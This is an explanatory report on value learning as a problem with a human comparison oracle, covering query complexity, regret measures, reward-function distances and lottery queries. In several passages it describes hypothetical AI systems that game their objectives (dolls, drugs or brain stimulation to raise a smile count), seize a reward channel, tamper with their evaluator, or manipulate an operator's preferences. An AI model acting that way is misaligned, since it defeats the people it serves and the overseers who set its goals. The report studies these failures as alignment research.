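# Value learning with a human comparison oracle: query complexity and regret

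## How can value learning be stated as a problem with a comparison oracle?

Value learning is the problem of building a machine that finds out what a person wants and then acts on it. It is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Decision theorists usually describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns each possible result a number that is higher for results the person likes better. Researchers usually think a programmer can't write this function down, so the machine has to work it out from evidence.

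A machine can learn about a person's values by describing two results and asking which is better. This kind of evidence is simple enough to prove theorems about. The person acts as an oracle, which in computer science means a black box that answers one kind of question. An algorithm that learns this way can do badly by needing many questions or by making choices that fall short of the best one available. The number of questions it needs is its query complexity, and the shortfall is its regret.

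### Why not write the function down?

In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Nate Soares imagines a superintelligent system whose programmers have told it to cure cancer. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories over the biosphere or kidnapping test subjects. The programmers meant to exclude these actions but didn't say so, and the system follows the goal as written. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares wrote the report, released it as the last of six on its research agenda.

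Adding the missing clauses may not fix the objective. Soares gives the example of a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard for a system that recognises happy faces and voices and then acts to produce more of them. The system's highest-scoring plan would be to build vast numbers of cheap animatronic dolls that trigger the recogniser. If the programmers insist on real humans, the system can drug them. If the programmers forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly. Each patch closes one route, and the system keeps maximising the same count by the nearest route still open. Soares takes the general mechanism from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and the person may care a great deal about one of them.

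Soares also assumes, without arguing for it, that human value has many dimensions and that failure on a single one could destroy nearly all of it. The case against patching holds without this stronger thesis, because it requires only that the programmer forgot one important variable.

Four years earlier, Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, had proposed leaving the function open. His target was reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much of a numerical reward signal as it can. The goal of such an agent is reward, and Dewey argued that this goal doesn't match human goals. His "value learner" starts instead with a pool of candidate utility functions and a probability for each. After a history h, it takes the action y that maximises

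Σₓ P(x | h, y) · Σᵤ P(u | x) · u(x)

where x runs over the complete histories that might follow and u over the candidates. The inner sum is the average utility of a history across the pool, and it uses the probabilities that the evidence in that history would justify. Say there are two candidates, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 whatever happens. A plan worth 1 under the likelier candidate and 0 under the other has an average of 0.8. A plan worth 0.9 under both has an average of 0.9, so the agent takes it. *Superintelligence 21*, a post from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares this to wanting to help a friend without knowing what she needs: one follows one's best guess and meanwhile tries to learn more.

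Dewey's scheme works for any unknown utility function, but only if the designers supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". Soares considers using labelled examples as this evidence. A set of examples that rates happy people high and suffering people low contains no information about how to rate dolls, so a safe learner would have to notice such gaps and ask its operators about them. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and doesn't ask whether people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest. This is a concern about query complexity, though he doesn't quantify it.

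### The formal statement

The problem begins with a set X of outcomes. An outcome is anything the machine can ask the person to compare, such as an object, the result of a plan, or a whole history of the world. The person has a utility function U, which gives each outcome x a number U(x). The machine never sees U, but it has a utility class 𝒰, the set of functions that U might be. This class amounts to Dewey's pool without the probabilities.

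The choice of class affects how much the machine learns from each answer and whether it can learn the true U at all. Suppose some plans differ only in cost, and the class contains only functions of the form U(x) = w · cost(x), where w is not zero. Then the person either likes spending or dislikes it, and one question about two plans of different cost settles the whole ranking. If the class instead contains every function on X, the machine learns very little about the other plans from one answer about two of them. If the true U lies outside the class, the machine cannot learn it from any number of answers. For example, if the class contains only functions of the number of smiles, none of them depends on who is smiling, so the machine cannot learn to prefer smiling people to smiling dolls.

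The comparison oracle H is a function of two outcomes:

H(x, y) = 1 if U(x) > U(y), and H(x, y) = 0 otherwise.

A 0 therefore covers two cases, that y is better and that the two are equally good. To distinguish them, a learner can make a second query, meaning another call to H, with the order reversed, and a second 0 means a tie. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) instead treats each response by an AI system as either good or bad, and its comparison function returns a third value when both responses have the same reward. This avoids the second query but makes queries harder to count, since a three-way answer can carry more than one bit of information, while each query under the two-valued rule returns at most one.

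The learner is a procedure that at every step either picks a pair to ask about or stops and hands over its output. An adaptive learner picks each pair in the light of earlier answers. A passive learner doesn't pick at all: it receives random pairs together with H's answers to them. Either way, what it knows about U after t queries comes down to the set

𝒰ₜ = {u in 𝒰 : u agrees with all t answers}.

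Two functions that both remain in this set look identical to the learner, however much their numbers differ. Take utilities between 0 and 1 and square them all, and H gives exactly the same answers as before. Comparisons between sure outcomes reveal the order of the utilities, then, and reveal their sizes only so far as the class already ties sizes to order. (Questions about gambles can get further.)

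This exact problem statement has no obvious founding paper. The closest work may be *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), in which a learner acts in rounds, can ask an expert to compare two actions, receives noisy answers, and tries to keep both its regret and its number of queries low. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) explicitly defines a comparison oracle as a model of human evaluators. The oracle compares trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and its answers depend on the underlying reward through a "link function" that allows for error.

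Writers on alignment had mostly assumed that a machine could query humans without limit. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on learning one utility function that captures everything humans care about, allows arbitrarily many queries to a human, and even experiments that put people in simulated worlds with fake memories. The essay acknowledges that this assumption lets one ignore, for example, the danger that a machine acts on its estimate before the estimate has settled, which is the danger that regret measures. Researchers in alignment and preference learning also rarely engaged with each other's work. In the online discussion of Soares's report, *The Value Learning Problem*, a reader asked whether the report covered existing work on preference learning, and the answer began "Not really".

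### Eight plans and three questions

Suppose a machine can carry out one of eight plans, a to h. The person's utilities for them, which the machine can't see, are these:

| Plan | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden utility | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The plans are lettered from best to worst for the reader's convenience, but the learner doesn't know this. Let its utility class be every function that gives the eight plans eight different numbers. Only the order in which such a function ranks the plans matters for H, and there are 8! = 40,320 possible orders.

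The learner first asks about d and f. Since 0.50 is greater than 0.20, H(d, f) = 1. Half of the 40,320 orders place d above f, so 20,160 remain. The learner then asks about g and b. Since 0.10 is less than 0.95, H(g, b) = 0. This class contains no ties, so the learner can conclude that b is better than g, which leaves 10,080 orders.

The third question shows how adaptivity helps. To find the best plan, the learner gains more by comparing the two earlier winners, d and b, than the two losers, f and g. It asks about d and b and gets H(d, b) = 0. So b is better than d, which is better than f, and b is also better than g. The number of possible orders has halved again, to 5,040, and only five plans, a, b, c, e and h, can still be the best. Asking about b and f next would be a waste because the learner can already infer the answer, but a passive learner may well receive that pair.

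If the machine had to act at this point, it might reasonably choose b, the plan with the most wins. The person would then lose 0.05, since a is worth 1.00 and b is worth 0.95. But the machine couldn't infer from H's answers that the loss was this small, because those answers are also consistent with a or h being far better than b.

### What the learner has to hand over

So far the learner has had to output only a single choice, so most of the ranking is irrelevant. The order of g and h, for example, doesn't matter if the learner will carry out neither. If the learner must output a complete ranking instead, the order of g and h matters as much as the order of a and b, and the number of possible outputs rises from eight to 40,320.

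A utility function is an even more demanding output, and for it the difference between predicting answers and recovering numbers becomes important. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) studies linear functions, where utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features. From error-free answers about random pairs, a learner can efficiently learn to predict the person's answers to new pairs. But the paper proves that no learner can effectively recover the weights from only polynomially many such answers.

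A learner can have a badly wrong weight and still predict almost every answer if few questions expose the error. Suppose the features are speed and safety, and in nearly all the random pairs one plan is much faster than the other while their safety barely differs. A learner with a badly wrong weight on safety will then err only on the rare pair that trades a little speed against a lot of safety. This is harmless if the machine only faces pairs like the ones it has seen, but much less so if it searches for the plan with the highest estimated utility, because such a search tends to find unusual plans.

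The last kind of output is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. A policy can lead to many trajectories, so its value is an average over them. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* lets its learner ask only about trajectories that the algorithm has generated, so the learner can't invent a pair just because the answer would be informative.

Rules that cover many situations raise a further difficulty, which *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (2021) analyses. Suppose no rule available to the machine gets both Monday and Tuesday right. The person can say which action is better on each day, but those answers don't show which mistake would be worse, so the machine needs a comparison that covers both days at once. The paper calls a question about k situations a k-comparison and works out how the loss in utility depends on k. At the largest k, the person compares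 whole rules across all situations. This permits the best possible estimate but, as the paper notes, puts the entire burden of learning on the human.

### Why ask for comparisons and not for scores?

A learner would get much more information if it could ask "how good is this plan?" and receive a number such as 0.70. Eight such questions would reveal the full table above, including the gaps. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, which connects learning theory with auctions in which people bid on bundles of items, treats these value queries as natural, but bidders can answer them in money.

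There is no such unit outside an auction. A person who says "seven out of ten" has to decide what ten means and keep it fixed from one question to the next, and they may not. A comparison needs no scale, because the person sees both outcomes at once. The technical papers mostly don't argue this point. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* assumes that the learner can't observe the reward and that the oracle's answers are consistent with it. Comparisons also matter in practice because people already train systems on them. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* lists language models, recommendation systems and algorithms for matching kidney donors with patients.

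A comparison doesn't show how much better one plan is than another. In the example, plan d beats f by 0.30 and b beats g by 0.85, but the learner gets the same single bit from each comparison. It also can't determine when it has reached a plan so close to the best that further questions aren't worth the person's time.

### Alignment as agreement between two orders

One can also state the goal without an oracle or a learner, as a relation between the machine's preferences and the person's. Let U_A be the machine's own utility function. The machine's order should respect the person's: for all outcomes x and y, if U(x) ≤ U(y) then U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y). This is weaker than requiring U_A to equal U, which would be too strong because utilities have no common scale across agents. An advantage of this condition is that one can rewrite it using only "at least as good as", so it still makes sense for someone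 who has preferences but no utility function.

With weak inequalities, a machine that assigns every outcome the same number passes this test for every possible person, and it might then carry out plan h. The definition should instead require U_A(x) < U_A(y) whenever U(x) < U(y). The machine may then break the person's ties in any way, but it must preserve every strict preference.

Even the repaired condition does not distinguish small errors from large ones. A machine that only swaps a and b violates it, as does a machine that puts h at the top, although the first error would lose the person 0.05 and the second 1.00. The condition also does not specify how the machine should learn the right order or how much of the person's time it may take. The oracle formulation addresses both problems, but it assumes a U whose differences are meaningful.

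### Knowing the ranking and acting on it

Even if the machine has a perfect copy of the person's ranking, nothing in the definition of H makes it carry out plan a. Soares draws an analogy to humans, who have found out that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but don't conclude from this that contraceptives are abhorrent. He argues that a machine can likewise understand its designers' intentions without pursuing them, unless they build it to do so.

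A dispute began in 2023 over how much of the difficulty lies on each side of this line. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* used the term value identification for the task of producing an explicit function that tells people how good any outcome is. He distinguished this from understanding values, since a machine that understands them may lie or stay silent, and from getting a machine to care about them. He argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that year, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average human. He also claimed that MIRI's researchers had once treated identification as a hard problem in its own right, citing, among other evidence, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", an essay by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky about a wish that fails because it leaves out most of what the wisher wants. If he was right, GPT-4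 was evidence that alignment is easier than they had thought.

Barnett summarises MIRI's reply, in what he calls a caricature, as saying that the argument had always been about getting an AI to care. He also quotes Soares as placing most of the problem in pointing powerful cognition "at anything at all". This reply has some merit. A function that judges outcomes about as well as a person was always available in some form, because a machine could have asked a person. "Hooking up" a maximiser to such a function is also a substantial step. The function has to exist physically, as a program on a computer or a human at a keyboard, and tampering with it may be the easiest way for a capable maximiser to get a high number. Soares makes the same point about reward signals, which produce the intended behaviour only until the system can seize control of the reward channel.

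Barnett may well be right about what MIRI's researchers used to say, but that makes little difference to the oracle model. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. The oracle model assumes a working source of value judgements, and the problem is how to use it with few queries. A theorem that bounds an algorithm's regret also assumes that the agent carries out whatever the algorithm selects.

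The formal statement makes two more assumptions. One is that X does not change. Soares describes programmers who teach a system to value diamond, defined by carbon atoms and the bonds between them. The system then adopts a better physics whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, and it may no longer find any carbon atoms in its model of the world. If so, its training examples, though unchanged, no longer refer to anything in that model. Answers from H would have the same problem if the machine changed how it describes outcomes after asking about them.

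The other is that U does not change while the machine asks about it, since H is a fixed function. With real people, Soares observes, any question a system asks will affect the operator, and a system that models this may rate highly those actions that make the operator's preferences easier to satisfy. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when an agent that is still acquiring its values has a motive to interfere with the process, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive. A learner in the oracle model also lacks this motive, because none of its queries can change U.

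## What should count as query complexity and as regret?

### Counting questions

Counting calls to H is easy. It is harder to say what the learner must achieve with them, and for which people. Let N(A, U) be the number of queries that algorithm A makes before it stops, when the hidden utility function is U. The worst-case query complexity of A is the largest such number over the utility class:

max N(A, U) over all U in 𝒰

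This assumes that A reaches its goal for every U in the class. If the learner starts with a prior probability for each function, as Dewey's value learner does, one can instead use the expected query complexity, which is the average of N(A, U) under those probabilities.

The worst-case and average numbers of questions can favour different algorithms. Suppose a person is one of four types, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the machine has to identify which. One algorithm splits the types two against two and then splits the remaining pair, so it always needs two questions. Another first asks a question that separates the common type from the rest, then checks the other types one by one. It needs one question for the common type, two for the next and three for each of the last two, or 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.5 on average. This is fewer than the first algorithm needs on average,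 but the second algorithm needs three questions in the worst case.

Learning theorists often define query complexity as the smallest t such that, for every U in the class, the learner's regret after t queries is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This definition tolerates a small shortfall, ε, and a small chance of failure, δ. The probability is over the randomness in the learning, such as the pairs a passive learner receives or errors in the answers. It is not over U, so the guarantee must hold for each possible person separately. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a learner facing the eight plans may hand over b instead of a, but it may hand over c or anything worse in at most 1% of runs.

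The number of questions depends heavily on what the algorithm must guarantee before it stops. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) presents an algorithm that finds a user's favourite item in a database. It asks 29 questions when the user cares about two attributes and 42 when the user cares about five, while an older method, UtilityApprox, needs about 1,100. Some of this difference comes from the stopping rules. The new algorithm stops once it can certify a favourite. In this experiment, UtilityApprox had to continue until its total uncertainty about the user's weights fell below a billionth, which is more precision than choosing an item requires, or until it reached a cap of 10,000 questions.

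A count for one algorithm also can't show how hard the problem is, because somebody may find a better algorithm. The query complexity of the problem itself is the smallest worst case that any algorithm achieves:

min over A of max over U of N(A, U)

An upper bound on this number requires one algorithm that works for every U. A lower bound requires a proof that every algorithm asks at least that many questions on some U, which may differ between algorithms. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026) proves both kinds of bound on the amount of data a learner needs, in terms of a "query dimension" of the class. The upper bound holds whenever this dimension is finite. The lower bound grows in proportion to the dimension but requires an extra condition on the class.

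Faster computers can't reduce a lower bound on queries, because the missing information is in the person's head. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* proves a similar result for a broader problem, in which several agents, including humans, must approximately agree on several objectives. Once there are enough agents or objectives, no amount of computing power removes the communication overhead.

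An algorithm that asks very few questions can still be useless if its computations take too long. Twenty plans have 20! possible orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A learner that checked every order to find the most informative question, at a billion orders a second, would take 77 years to ask its first one. Wu and Sun (2023) therefore consider regret, computing time and number of queries separately in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*. They note that several earlier algorithms with good regret bounds are computationally intractable even when all states and actions fit in a table.

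*Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) also counts only calls to an oracle and ignores the computation between calls. Its oracle is a program that finds the rule best fitting the data, so each call represents a large computation. Calls to a human oracle are counted separately because the person's patience is much scarcer than processor time.

### Simple, cumulative and Bayesian regret

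If the machine asks its questions and then makes one choice x̂, the natural measure is simple regret:

r = max U(x) − U(x̂), with the maximum over all x in X

Among the eight plans, choosing b has a simple regret of 1.00 − 0.95 = 0.05, and choosing d has a simple regret of 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. After the three questions in the example, a learner that picked at random among the five plans that could still be the best (a, b, c, e and h) would have an expected regret of (0 + 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.60 + 1.00)/5 = 0.39. Dividing regret by the difference between the best and worst utilities is often useful because it gives a normalised regret between 0 and 1. For the eight plans that difference is 1, so these regrets are already normalised.

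An agent that acts again and again accumulates losses while it learns. If it chooses xₜ in round t and the best available choice in that round is xₜ*, its cumulative regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σₜ [U(xₜ*) − U(xₜ)]

with t running from 1 to T. Carrying out b a hundred times costs 5, and carrying out d a hundred times costs 50. Researchers usually want R(T) to grow more slowly than T, because the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. Regret that grows in proportion to T means that the agent never stops making mistakes of a certain average size. (An agent that makes a mistake nobody can undo may end up there whatever it learns later.)

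When the same plans are available every round, an agent with low cumulative regret can easily achieve low simple regret too. If it outputs one of its T past choices uniformly at random, its expected simple regret is exactly R(T)/T. Low simple regret doesn't guarantee low cumulative regret, because the agent may try terrible plans before settling on a good one.

Whether asking about a terrible plan costs anything depends on the set-up. In the basic oracle model the machine can describe plan h and ask about it without carrying it out. Wu and Sun's agent works in a Markov decision process, a model of acting in steps where each action changes the state and so the later options. In each round it has to run two policies, and only then can it ask the person to compare the results. Their regret therefore adds up both shortfalls:

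R(T) = Σₜ [2V* − V(πₜ⁰) − V(πₜ¹)]

Here V(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, and V* is that of the best policy. If the two policies in a round were equivalent to plans b and d, the round would add 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 to the regret.

Bayesian regret is the expected value of R(T) when U is drawn from the prior. Wu and Sun define a Bayesian query count the same way. Averaging over possible people can hide a large regret that affects few of them. If a choice has zero regret for 99 per cent of possible people and a regret of 1 for the rest, its Bayesian regret is only 0.01, but its worst-case regret is 1. The minimax regret rule selects the choice with the smallest worst-case regret.

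In this report, regret measures the machine's choices, and H's answers depend only on U. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also defines regret as the shortfall from the best decision in the same context, but uses it to model how a person compares two responses. In that model, the person judges how far each falls short of the best possible response.

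### Why one number isn't enough

An agent that never asks a query minimizes its query count but can incur high regret. Suppose it must choose every day between two plans, one worth 1 to the person and the other worth 0, and gets no other feedback. If it picks the first plan with probability p, its expected regret after T days is (1 − p)T if the person likes the first plan and pT if the person likes the second. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so the agent's worst-case regret is linear in T.

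An agent can also achieve zero regret by asking about everything. Suppose it must choose one of eight new plans each morning. A knockout tournament finds the best of the eight with seven comparisons, so an agent that runs one every day has no regret, but it asks 2,555 questions a year to make one decision a day.

Researchers can state the two measures as a pair of bounds, (R(T), Q(T)), where Q(T) is the number of queries in T rounds. Wu and Sun's bounds, for a person whose answers contain random errors, are roughly

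R(T) ≈ T^(1−β) and Q(T) ≈ T^(2β)

where the designer sets β anywhere from 0 to ½. At β = 0 the agent asks hardly anything and its regret is linear. At β = ½ its regret grows like √T but it asks in every round. For 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, β = ¼ allows a regret of 1,000 with 100 questions, while β = ½ allows a regret of 100 with 10,000 questions. Halving the regret takes four times as many questions. A lower bound that Sekhari and colleagues proved for a simpler setting implies that no algorithm can improve on these exponents for every problem.

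Constant factors in regret bounds can be larger than the notation suggests. Wu and Sun's bound contains a factor of about √κ, where κ reflects how hard it is to infer a difference in reward from error-prone answers. Under the most common model of human error, κ is 2 + eⁿ + e⁻ⁿ for a trajectory of n steps with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, so κ is about 22,000 for ten steps. A newer bound in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also has the factor √κ.

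The alternative is to set a price c on each question and minimise one total:

R(T) + c · Q(T)

In the example with eight plans, stopping after three questions and choosing b gives a total loss of 0.05 + 3c. Asking four more questions would identify a, for a total loss of 7c. The extra questions reduce the total loss only if c is below 0.0125. The learner can't do this calculation, though, because it doesn't know the gap between a and b.

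Adding a fixed penalty c per question to the regret also changes which learner looks best over many rounds. With Wu and Sun's exponents, the total grows like T^(1−β) + c · T^(2β). The larger exponent is smallest when the two are equal, at β = ⅓, where the total grows like T^(2/3). The agent with the lowest regret, β = ½, does worse on this measure because it asks a question every round, which makes its total linear in T.

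The weakness of a single total is that it requires choosing c, the weight on each query. Utilities have no natural unit, so c is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of U. People also get tired, so c should probably be higher for the thousandth question of the day than for the first. Separate bounds on regret and queries avoid this choice, but they can't rank two algorithms when one has less regret and the other asks fewer questions.

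### Compared with what?

All these formulas compare the agent with an ideal agent that chooses best under the true U. If the plans' results are uncertain, the usual ideal also knows facts about the world that the real agent lacks. Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* examines such a case, in which Alice, who lives in Dominica, gives money to a charity to save someone in Africa and may never see the result. Kosoy notes that an agent that relies on asking humans questions is often in Alice's position, because the questions are costly and it can't ask them continuously.

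Kosoy points out that replacing the unseen reward with the agent's own expectation of it, as one might to get round this, preserves expected utility but changes Bayesian regret. Suppose Alice can give to one of two charities, one of which does good worth 1 and the other none, and she has no idea which. Her expected utility is 0.5 either way. A donor who knows the answer gets 1, so Alice's regret is 0.5. If the reward is instead what Alice expects, both charities are worth 0.5 and nobody can do better, so her regret is zero even though she does the same amount of good.

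Kosoy has also proposed a notion of "subjective" regret, which compares an agent with the best agent that has all of the user's knowledge but need not know the true environment. Suppose plan a is worth 1.00 only because of a side effect that the user has never heard of, so she would expect 0.60 from it. Plan b is worth 0.95, as she would expect, and is the best plan given what she knows. An agent that picks b has a regret of 0.05 against the truth and a subjective regret of 0, while one that picks a has a regret of 0 against the truth and a subjective regret of 0.35.

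The argument for the subjective benchmark is that a machine can reach it by communicating. Everything the ideal agent knows is already in the user's head, so a good enough exchange of questions and answers could transfer it. The machine could not learn from comparisons about a side effect that the user is unaware of, and if asked, she would say that b is better. The argument against the benchmark is that people will often want a machine's help because it knows more than they do, and the benchmark counts its use of that knowledge as a loss. The benchmark also requires the user to have consistent beliefs from which to calculate expectations. Kosoy accepts that a "fickle" user, whose changes of mind don't follow any rule for updating on evidence, has no such beliefs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's later overview, describes a hypothetical protocol for reliably learning a user's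 values and acting on them.

The two benchmarks are the same if the person knows what each outcome involves and H reports U exactly, but they differ once the machine compares plans whose results the person can't foresee.

Sekhari and colleagues use a lower standard when their learner imitates an expert. They subtract the learner's value from that of the expert's policy, so regret is negative when the learner does better than the expert. If the expert habitually chose plan c and the machine chose b, the machine's regret would be 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25. Their bound includes a term for how far the learner can outdo the expert. But zero regret on this measure means only that the machine does as well as the expert, and the expert may not be very good.

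### Why accuracy can't replace regret

Regret is hard to measure because it depends on U, which nobody can observe. It is much easier to measure how accurately the learned model predicts the person's answers to new questions, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee low regret, because a model can predict almost every answer correctly and still rank the worst outcome first.

Suppose the model ranks h, the worst plan, first and orders the other seven correctly. It is wrong on exactly the pairs that contain h. If those pairs make up one in 10,000 of the test pairs, the model's error is at most 0.0001. But the machine carries out the top-ranked plan, h, so the normalised regret is 1.

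This can happen even with ordinary sampling. If all pairs of n outcomes are equally likely, a sampled pair contains the worst outcome with probability 2/n, or one in 10,000 when there are 20,000 outcomes. Wu and Sun mention that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, was trained with about 30,000 pieces of human feedback. A sample of that size would contain about three such pairs.

High enough accuracy does guarantee zero regret. If the machine picks some x̂ over the best outcome x*, its model must misorder the pair (x*, x̂), so its error is at least the probability of that pair. Regret is therefore zero if the error is smaller than the probability of every pair containing x*. But with 20,000 outcomes and uniform sampling, each pair has a probability of about one in 200 million, and no realistic test could establish an error that low.

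Low accuracy doesn't always lead to a bad choice, either. A model that ranks plan a first and the other seven plans in reverse order is wrong on 21 of the 28 pairs, but the machine that uses it still carries out the best plan.

Joar Skalse includes this gap in the research programme he sets out in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*. He asks how similar a learned reward function must be to the true one before it is safe to maximise, how to measure that similarity, which learning methods achieve it, and how much data they need. He also asks how badly a method fails when its assumptions about people are slightly wrong. His list of papers includes *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*.

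### Distances that do bound regret

A better substitute for accuracy would be a distance between the learned function and the true one that is small exactly when regret is small. The ordinary distance between the two functions' values doesn't work. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) observe in *STARC* that multiplying a reward function by a million moves it far without changing which policies it favours. Multiplying a function by a tiny positive number, and separately by the matching negative one, gives two functions that are very close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

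They standardise both functions before measuring the distance between them. For a single choice among a fixed set of outcomes, one can subtract each function's average, then divide the result by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. This removes differences of origin and scale, which don't affect any decision, even about gambles, so the remaining distance reflects real disagreement. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves this distance so that it lies between 0 and 1.

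This recipe gives the following results for three learned models of the eight plans' values. The first model swaps the values of a and b. The second gives h a value of 1.05 and gets every other value right. The third keeps a at 1.00 and assigns the other seven values in reverse order.

| Learned model | Wrong pairs, of 28 | Distance from U | Regret of its top plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b swapped | 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
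| h moved to the top | 7 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| a first, the rest reversed | 21 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the distance is large even though the regret is zero, because the distance tracks the worst regret over all the choices the model might be used to make, and the model happens to pick the best plan in this one. If plan a became unavailable, the machine would switch to h and lose 0.95 compared with b.

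Standardising is more complicated when the agent acts in steps, because very different reward functions can rank all policies identically. For example, a designer can add a bonus for entering a state and take it back (allowing for discounting) when the agent leaves, or move reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its expected value the same. Skalse and colleagues first map all functions that differ only in these ways to one representative, then rescale and measure the distance as before. They call any such distance a STARC metric.

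Let R₁ be the true reward function and R₂ the learned one, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under each. Suppose the machine switches from π₁ to π₂ because R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a constant K, the same for every pair of reward functions, such that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ K · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The left side is the true loss from the switch, and the bracket is the range between the best and the worst policy. If K were 5 and the distance 0.01, the loss would be at most 5 per cent of that range. They also prove a matching lower bound: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the product of the distance and the range. So a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and any other distance with both bounds can differ from a STARC metric only by constant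 factors. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and do not specify how large K is.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier distance, EPIC, which also has a regret bound that falls to zero as the distance does. Skalse and colleagues object that this bound grows with the size of the rewards, which can be enormous even when the best and worst policies are almost equally good. The bound may then be at least as large as the whole difference in value between those two policies. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies in the same order.

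In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the STARC metric closest in design to EPIC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, against 0.778 for EPIC. But in a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, the metric estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two functions whose true distance is zero, probably because the sampling errors all add up in the same direction. It still put four alternative reward functions in the expected order of similarity to the original. Estimates like these can rank learned models, but putting them into the inequality above wouldn't give a useful bound.

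A more basic problem with such distances is that a value learner would need the true reward function to calculate them. They are useful in proofs, and in experiments where the researcher has written down the true function. A learner with only H can at best try to show that every function still consistent with the answers is close to U. But H can't distinguish U from its square, and the distance between them is 0.13 for the eight plans. Under U, plan c is worth 0.70 and an even chance of a or f averages 0.60, so the person would rather have c for certain. Under the square of U, c is worth 0.49 and the gamble 0.52. A learner that settled on the square would therefore take the gamble, which is worth 0.10 less to her on average, even though it had predicted all her comparisons correctly.

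## What can comparisons reveal about how much better one outcome is?

Squaring is one of many changes to U that leave every answer from H the same. Let φ be any strictly increasing function, so that φ(s) > φ(t) whenever s > t, and let V(x) = φ(U(x)). If U(x) > U(y), then V(x) > V(y), so H returns 1 whether the person's function is U or V. If U(x) ≤ U(y), then V(x) ≤ V(y), so H returns 0 in both cases. An algorithm's first question therefore gets the same answer for U and V. Its second question can depend only on that answer, so it is also the same for both and gets the same answer. The same argument applies to every later question, so the algorithm's output is the same for U and V, however long it runs.

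An increasing function never changes which outcome comes first, so comparisons between sure outcomes are enough to find plan a. They aren't enough to rank gambles, because the value of a gamble is an average and φ, like squaring, can change which of two averages is larger. (A person who sometimes answers wrongly gives away a little more than the order, because she errs more often when two outcomes are close.)

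### A choice that the ranking can't settle

Suppose the machine must either carry out plan c for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of a or h. Set U(a) to 1 and U(h) to 0, so the gamble is worth 0.5. Even if the machine has the complete ranking of the eight plans, it knows only that U(c) lies between U(d) and U(b), and all three values could be close to 1 or close to 0. If U(c) is close to 1, taking the gamble leads to a regret of nearly 0.5, and if U(c) is close to 0, choosing c does. Tossing a coin to choose between the two options halves the worst-case expected regret to 0.25, which is the lowest the machine can guarantee from the ranking alone. In fact U(c) is 0.70, so the gamble would be worth 0.20 less to the person than c.

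The order of the outcomes is enough to settle some gambles. An even chance of a or c is better than an even chance of b or d, whatever values the outcomes have, because a is better than b and c is better than d. The order may not be enough when one option offers both something better and something worse than the other. Most real plans are like this, since their results are uncertain.

### Letting H compare lotteries

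Letting the learner ask about lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities, solves this problem. H then returns 1 if the first lottery has the higher expected utility. The learner can ask whether the person prefers c to a lottery that yields a with probability p and h otherwise. That lottery has expected utility p, so the answer shows whether U(c) is greater than p. Decision analysts call this question a standard gamble.

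This assumes that the person values a lottery at the average utility of its results. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard justification in 1944. They started with a person's preferences between lotteries and placed four conditions on them:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
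- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a larger lottery never makes that lottery worse.

Their theorem is that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. Any other function that represents her preferences in this way has the form s·u + t, where s is positive. Squaring U is not a change of this form, so comparisons between lotteries can distinguish U² from U.

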